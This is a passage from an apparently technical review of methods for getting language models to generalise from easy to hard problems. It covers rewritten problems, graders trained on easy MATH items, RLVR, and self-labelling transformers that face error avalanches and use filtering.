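Another remedy is to rewrite the hard problems. The same study hid one of the numbers in each question, supplied the original answer and asked for the hidden number. For example, "How far does a car travel in 3 hours at 50 km an hour?" would become "A car travels 150 km in z hours at 50 km an hour. What is z?" Training on the rewritten problems instead of the originals raised the score on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 68.4% and the score on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 13.3%. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is three more correct answers.

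*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) also turns hard problems into simpler versions that the model can sometimes solve. Up to 18.9% of its hard problems became solvable during training, compared with the 1–4% it cites for earlier methods. Like the hints in Qu's method, these rewrites fill a gap in the range of difficulty.

A developer might instead use success rates to choose only problems of medium difficulty, but this is reliable only when the answer key is. *GradAlign* showed that when rewards are random, the model can appear to solve a problem about half the time, which makes the problem look medium in difficulty.

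### Letting a grader judge the hard problems

All of the reinforcement learning above relies on known answers. Before this approach became common, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried to do without answers to hard problems. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that learns to grade solutions to easy problems might also grade solutions to hard ones.

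The researchers divided the MATH dataset into easy problems, from levels 1 to 3, and hard problems, from levels 4 and 5. They trained a grader on labelled solutions to the easy problems, including labels for individual steps, and then used it in two ways. In weighted voting, another model writes many solutions to a problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by the grader's score. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score serves as a reward on hard problems whose answers are unknown.

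Weighted voting beat ordinary majority voting, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34B model reached 52.5% accuracy on a test set with all five difficulty levels, although its human supervision came only from easy problems. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% with a model of the same size fine-tuned on easy problems.

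Reinforcement learning brought a smaller gain on hard problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that a 7B model solved with one attempt at each.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Supervised, all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, easy problems with known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, all problems with the easy-trained grader | 53.8 | 16.0 |

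The rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on the 262 hard test problems amounts to three more correct answers. Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The models in the first and third rows were trained on the same easy problems, but the third-row model had already been through supervised fine-tuning on them, so it received more training as well as a different kind.

Sun and colleagues conclude that graders generalise from easy to hard better than models that write solutions. The voting results support this, but plain fine-tuning on easy problems did nearly as well as fine-tuning on all levels. It trailed by at most 3.2 points in single attempts at the whole test set, and in the table it did slightly better on the hard problems. A grader trained on introductory programming problems also helped select better solutions to harder ones, so the approach is not limited to maths.

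Since then, RLVR has become the dominant form of reinforcement learning for reasoning. It uses a program to compare the model's final answer with a known one. This check is harder to exploit than a learned grader, though it still rewards lucky guesses. But it requires the answer to every hard training problem, which Sun's grader was designed to avoid.

### Letting the model label slightly harder problems

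A model can also write its own labels for problems just beyond its training range. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained small transformers on correct examples of a task. Each model then answered problems one step harder, and the researchers retrained it with those answers added to the training set. They repeated this with harder problems each round. The method uses supervised training throughout, but the model's own attempts supply the new examples, as in reinforcement learning.

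In one experiment, the model started with correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the units first. In each round it labelled 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer than before. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits. A model that started by copying strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of more than 120.

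#### How errors accumulate

The method works only while the model's labels stay accurate. Some labels in each round are wrong, and training on them makes the model less accurate on the next length, where it produces more wrong labels. Suppose the share of correct labels is multiplied by 0.99 each round. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds, after which only about 43% of the labels would be correct. Lee and colleagues call this kind of collapse an error avalanche.

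To find out how many errors the model could tolerate, the researchers added wrong answers to the sums after round 5 or round 20 and continued training for five more rounds. The model collapsed only when errors exceeded a certain level, which was higher at round 20 than at round 5. Realistic errors, such as missing digits near the end, did more harm than random answers, perhaps because they teach a consistent wrong rule.

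The model's accuracy on sums it had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds, so it was memorising its mistakes rather than correcting them. It could still improve on longer sums if it made few enough of these errors.

#### Filtering the labels

Reversed addition and copying needed no filtering, but harder tasks did. Lee and colleagues used two filters that work without access to the correct answers. The first discards answers that are much shorter than the longest ones in the same batch, because the models' most common error was leaving out digits or steps. With this filter, a model that started with ordinary left-to-right sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits. Without it, performance collapsed within 10 rounds.

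The second filter uses several copies of the model, trained from different random starts, and keeps only the answers that most of them agree on. Individual models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit one correctly only 31% of the time on average. When at least four of five models gave the same answer, that answer was right 93.3% of the time, because different models rarely make the same mistake. With both filters, the models went from multiplying five-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

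In mazes, the models started with paths of up to 9 moves. Keeping only the answers that three models agreed on extended this to 30 moves and worked about as well as using a program to check whether each path was valid.

The method still needs a supply of problems at each new level of difficulty, and the model must already solve some of them. Lee and colleagues found that models trained to multiply without written steps generalised too poorly for the process to start. The size of each increase in difficulty also matters. Going directly from five-digit to six-digit multiplication worked badly, so they lengthened one number at a time. A faster schedule, which made larger increases as the model improved, reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But it chose each increase by checking the model's answers against correct ones, which a developer would not normally have for the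 harder problems.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* splits a harder problem into parts within the model's training range, combines the model's answers to them, and uses the result as a label for the whole problem. It leaves out combinations prone to systematic errors, but the trained models could still solve problems of the kinds left out. The method depends on knowing how to divide a hard problem into easier ones, which is straightforward for a long sum but not for most open questions.
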